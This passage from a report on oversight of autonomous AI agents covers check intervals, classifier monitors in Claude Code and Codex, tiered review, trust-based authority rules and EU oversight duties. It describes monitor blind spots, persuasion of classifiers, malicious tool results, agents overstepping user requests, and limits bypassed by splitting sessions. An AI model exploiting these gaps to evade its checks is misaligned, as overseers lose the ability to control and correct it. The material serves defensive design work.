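The owner also learns very little about rare disasters from trials. By the $3/n$ rule, 150 hours without a disaster are compatible with one every 50 hours. The owner can't wait to observe enough disasters to estimate their rate, so they have to limit the damage with spending caps, restricted access and approval before large payments.

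Finally, the 53 minutes are human task time, not time on the agent's clock. An agent that works four times as fast as a person does that much work in 13 minutes. If the owner sets a timer for 53 minutes, the agent does three and a half hours' worth of work before anyone checks it, and the chance of a new error rises from 7% to 26%. Waiting has the opposite effect, since an agent that waits all afternoon for a supplier's email does almost no work. The owner could avoid both problems by converting the interval into a number of orders or invoices.

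## Enforcing the limit and revising it

A limit of 53 minutes, or of ten orders, has no effect unless software outside the agent counts the orders and can block the eleventh. The owner also has to decide what to examine at each check, who does it, and what happens when the work fails.

### What starts the clock

The clock should start at the last check that the work passed. Starting it when a session opens is easier, but Chen and colleagues point out that one attempt at a task can span several sessions. If the clock restarted with each session, an agent that works in half-hour sessions would never reach a 53-minute limit, even if nobody checked its work for a month.

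A running count of orders avoids this problem. If an order takes a person about five minutes, 53 minutes comes to ten orders. Agents that work together need a shared count, just as they need a shared budget.

In the ten-day trial by Nijkamp and colleagues, a clock started each session. The session read the saved state, applied rules fixed in advance, acted, saved its state again, and chose when the next session would start. Letting the agent choose the start time saves computing time when nothing is happening, but an agent that fails to detect a problem could sleep for too long. An owner who copies the design should therefore set a maximum time between sessions.

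### What a check examines

A check can test whether the agent has permission for an action or whether the beliefs behind the action are true. These tests need different evidence, and the automatic checks in coding agents mostly test permission.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such check. A separate classifier model examines risky actions before they run. It doesn't examine actions that only read information, or edits inside the project folder, which are easy to undo. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the tool results because they can contain malicious instructions. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond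 the user's request.

However, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. It would miss the napkin problem for the same reason. If the owner has asked the agent to keep napkins in stock, an order for more looks legitimate, and the classifier doesn't see the stock count showing a full storeroom because that count is a tool result. So the shop also needs a check that compares the agent's notes with the shelves, the bank account and the suppliers' order pages, starting with the beliefs that the next orders depend on.

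Checks also have to cover work that one agent passes to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction as if a user had written it, so a task that no person asked for can look authorised. Anthropic runs the classifier when the first agent hands over the work and again when the results come back.

### People, models and layers of review

People reviewing a long stream of commands often approve dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed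 the same.

The testers' own files were not at stake, so developers may be more careful on real projects. The classifier also performs worse on subtler cases. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but read too much into something the user had said.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a similar reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside it. They illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions:

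- 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no review.
- The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses 7.
- After 4 of the refusals the agent finds a safer way to continue, and after 3 it asks the user.

The user therefore gets 3 interruptions instead of 720. The reviewer caught 90% of the invented test cases in which an agent overstepped. But it never sees what happens inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

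Reviewers can also work in layers. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for medical questions in which LLM agents play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. An agent that judges a case too risky passes it up a tier, and the system can also ask a human clinician. The system beat rival methods on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks and scored more than 3.2% higher on safety than single-tier versions. Feedback from clinicians raised its accuracy on a triage test from 40% to 60%.

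According to a later version of the paper, the tiered structure as a whole absorbed at most 24% of individual agents' errors. Removing the lowest tier did the most damage, and putting the strongest models there was nearly as safe as using them everywhere, probably because the upper tiers receive only what the lowest tier passes up. An owner who puts a cheap, weak checker first may therefore gain little from a strong one behind it. These tests used single questions, so they don't show whether the tiers would catch a false belief that persists for days.

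### Fixed intervals and triggers

A check at a fixed interval can find problems that give no warning, but it may come long after an obvious one. A trigger reacts at once, but only to the events it covers. Three triggers would suit a shop agent:

- An outcome the agent did not predict. The agent writes down the stock it expects after each delivery, and software calls for a check if the count differs by more than ten bags. Software should make the comparison, because agents in failed runs usually ignored contrary evidence.
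- Repeated failed actions. Claude Code goes back to asking the user once the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session.
- An approaching irreversible action, such as a payment to a new supplier. Here the check has to come before the action.

The agent can also stop and ask for clarification. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude Code does this more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent that is confidently wrong about the storeroom has no reason to ask about it. Kim and colleagues found that their system often requested human review when its agents were confident but judged the risk to be high. Risk is therefore a useful trigger for review even when the agent expresses no doubt.

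A trigger can also reduce what the agent may do instead of stopping it. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a rule called TRAP, which combines ratings of trust $T$, stability $S$ and risk $R$ into a readiness score

$$g = 0.5T + 0.3S - 0.2R.$$

The score determines which of six levels of authority the agent can hold. If the score falls by more than 0.10 in one interval, TRAP immediately cuts the agent's authority to the level the new score allows. To rise one level, the agent needs three consecutive scores at least 0.05 above the boundary.

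Shihab and colleagues tested TRAP on 100 simulated histories in which the agent's condition suddenly got worse and later recovered. TRAP cut authority immediately, while a rule that needed three readings before changing authority in either direction took two intervals to cut it. TRAP began restoring authority an average of 10.7 intervals after the recovery started, compared with 17.1 for the other rule. However, more of TRAP's increases came while trust was still low.

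TRAP responded poorly to gradual decline because it compares each score only with the one before it. When Shihab and colleagues spread the same deterioration over 5 to 20 intervals, TRAP cut authority in only four histories. On average, agents kept too much authority for 16 to 19 of the 20 intervals under TRAP, compared with about 10 under the other rule. A trigger set for a sudden error of ten bags would likewise miss a forecast that drifts by two bags a day. Comparing the current score with the one at which the agent earned its level of authority would help, and so would a stock count at fixed intervals. The owner therefore needs triggers for sudden trouble and irreversible actions, as well as checks at fixed intervals for slow drift.

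### After a failed check

Suppose a check on Tuesday finds that Monday's coffee order never went through. The response can have up to four parts:

1. Pause. Software blocks new payments and messages but lets the agent finish recording what it has already done.
2. Restore. The owner returns the agent's notes to a copy from before the error, or corrects the false entry directly.
3. Compensate. Someone reverses the effects outside the agent, for example by cancelling a delivery of filters that the shop ordered to go with the coffee.
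4. Hand over. If the agent can't fix the problem, a person takes over with a list of finished and unfinished actions and the evidence that the check found.

A restored agent may repeat a payment. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request a key and ignoring a second request with the same key. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent writes its request anew each time, so a retry may differ from the original and have a different key. It would be safer to base the key on the order's purpose, such as "coffee, week 23", which stays the same however the agent words the request.

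A run can often continue after a failed check. Claude Code prompts the agent to find a safer path, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals. Nijkamp and colleagues returned failed work with feedback, gave it to a stronger model after a second failure, and brought in a person if that didn't help.

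Retrying fixes a bad action but not a false belief. Wang and colleagues saw some response to a problem in 34 failed runs, but only 4 of those runs removed any of the error. If a check finds a false belief, the agent should therefore stay paused until its notes contain the correct value. *GATE-DT* (2026), a design for online and physical shops, includes a similar rule. It cuts an agent's authority immediately when trust falls, down to a complete stop if necessary. It restores authority one level at a time, and only after the affected transactions have been revalidated.

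### What products and governments require

Leading coding agents mainly limit what they may do without approval, and any limits on time or spending are optional. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the classifier by default instead of asking the user to approve each action. Users can also set Claude Code to end an unattended run after a chosen number of turns or amount of spending. Even without these limits, an unattended run ends after repeated refusals because there is nobody to ask.

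OpenAI offers three common approval policies for Codex. The agent can ask before running any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never ask. A person reviews the requests unless the user chooses the reviewing agent. OpenAI is stricter with its own staff. According to its *Running Codex safely*, staff must keep Codex in a sandbox, and the agent needs approval to contact unfamiliar websites.

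Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too readily, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but the article sets no maximum task length.

These duties don't bind anyone yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the oversight duty unchanged. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the expected date for the law to take full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes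 mostly cosmetic and argues that the EU only gained time. An agent that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, but one that orders coffee probably would not.

Singapore published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit which tools and data an agent can use, and decide which actions, such as irreversible ones, need a person's approval. Like the AI Act, it sets no limit on task length, so an owner who follows either text still has to choose an unchecked interval.

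### How limits fail

When people approve actions out of habit, the log still records a human review of every action. A high approval rate doesn't prove that this is happening. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but OpenAI's reviewing agent approves about 99% of requests, because most are harmless. A better test is to plant errors and see whether the reviewer catches fewer of them over time. Another sign is people switching the checks off. By June 2026, half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

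More frequent checks can make this worse. By the earlier interval formula, a reviewer whose detection rate falls from 17% to 5% should check the shop every 15 minutes instead of every 28, which would tire the reviewer further. It is better to ask a person fewer, larger questions and leave routine ones to software. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of single actions. They may reject more plans because plans contain more to object to, but they are at least reading them.

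Splitting a long task into short sessions can unintentionally bypass the limit. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists features of Claude Code and Codex that run work in loops, on schedules or towards a standing goal. Each session may be short while the project continues for weeks. The sign of this problem is a series of sessions with the same notes and goal and no independent check between them. Splitting is useful if each piece starts from a verified result, so the owner should count work across the whole project and reset the count only after a check.

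Starting a new session can also restart the time limit without removing a false belief. In the ten-day trial, a wrong entry in the agent's files would have survived every context reset. An owner can recognise the problem when the same mistake returns after a restart, or when a check finds an error older than the previous check. One remedy is to label every belief with the date it was last compared with the shop. A napkin count from March then keeps its March date, even if the agent copied it into a new file this morning.

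Stopping the agent can leave work half done. If software cuts it off between paying a supplier and recording the payment, the next session may pay again. If it stops in the middle of a price change, some shelf labels will be wrong. The signs of unfinished work are payments with no matching record and open orders that no agent or person is following up. The limit should block new jobs but let the agent finish or undo the current one, unless continuing would do more harm than stopping. Nijkamp and colleagues used a related safeguard that prevented a session from ending until its state was saved.

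### When to measure again

A limit applies only to the agent, tools and mix of jobs it was measured with. The owner should measure it again when any of these changes, and also on a fixed date, because suppliers and customers can change without notice. A newer model may be better on average but worse at ordering for this shop. *Soei* (2026) proposes granting coding agents autonomy separately for each type of task and replaying old tests to check whether an agent still qualifies. If an upgrade makes the results worse, the agent automatically loses a level of autonomy.

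*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) assigns trust levels to individual skills instead of whole agents. A sales agent might assess potential customers on its own but have no authority to negotiate contracts. An agent can't change its own trust levels. Software may lower a level after a serious failure, but only a person may raise one. The proposal leaves open how ordinary successes and failures should change a level.

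To revise the unchecked interval, the owner can repeat the original trial on a smaller scale. Suppose a new model has seven first failures in 50 hours of work. The estimated hazard rate rises from 0.087 to 0.14 per hour, and the interval falls from 53 minutes to 41. An agent no worse than the old one would have seven or more failures about 15% of the time, so the increase could be due to chance, but an interval that is slightly too short does little harm.

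If the new model has no failures in those 50 hours, its hazard rate could still be as high as 0.06 per hour by the $3/n$ rule. The owner could start with the interval that rate supports, about 63 minutes, and extend it as more results come in.

Irreversible actions call for more caution. One serious wrong payment is enough reason to require approval for every payment until the owner knows the cause, but raising the cap takes hundreds of correct payments. More autonomy may also require stronger safeguards. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* accepts higher autonomy only with tighter control of tools, clearer conditions for undoing changes, and better audit records.

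Like the agent, the checker needs retesting after a change. If the owner replaces the reviewer or the model behind an automatic check, the old detection rate no longer applies, so the owner should test the new checker on a fresh set of planted errors before relying on it.
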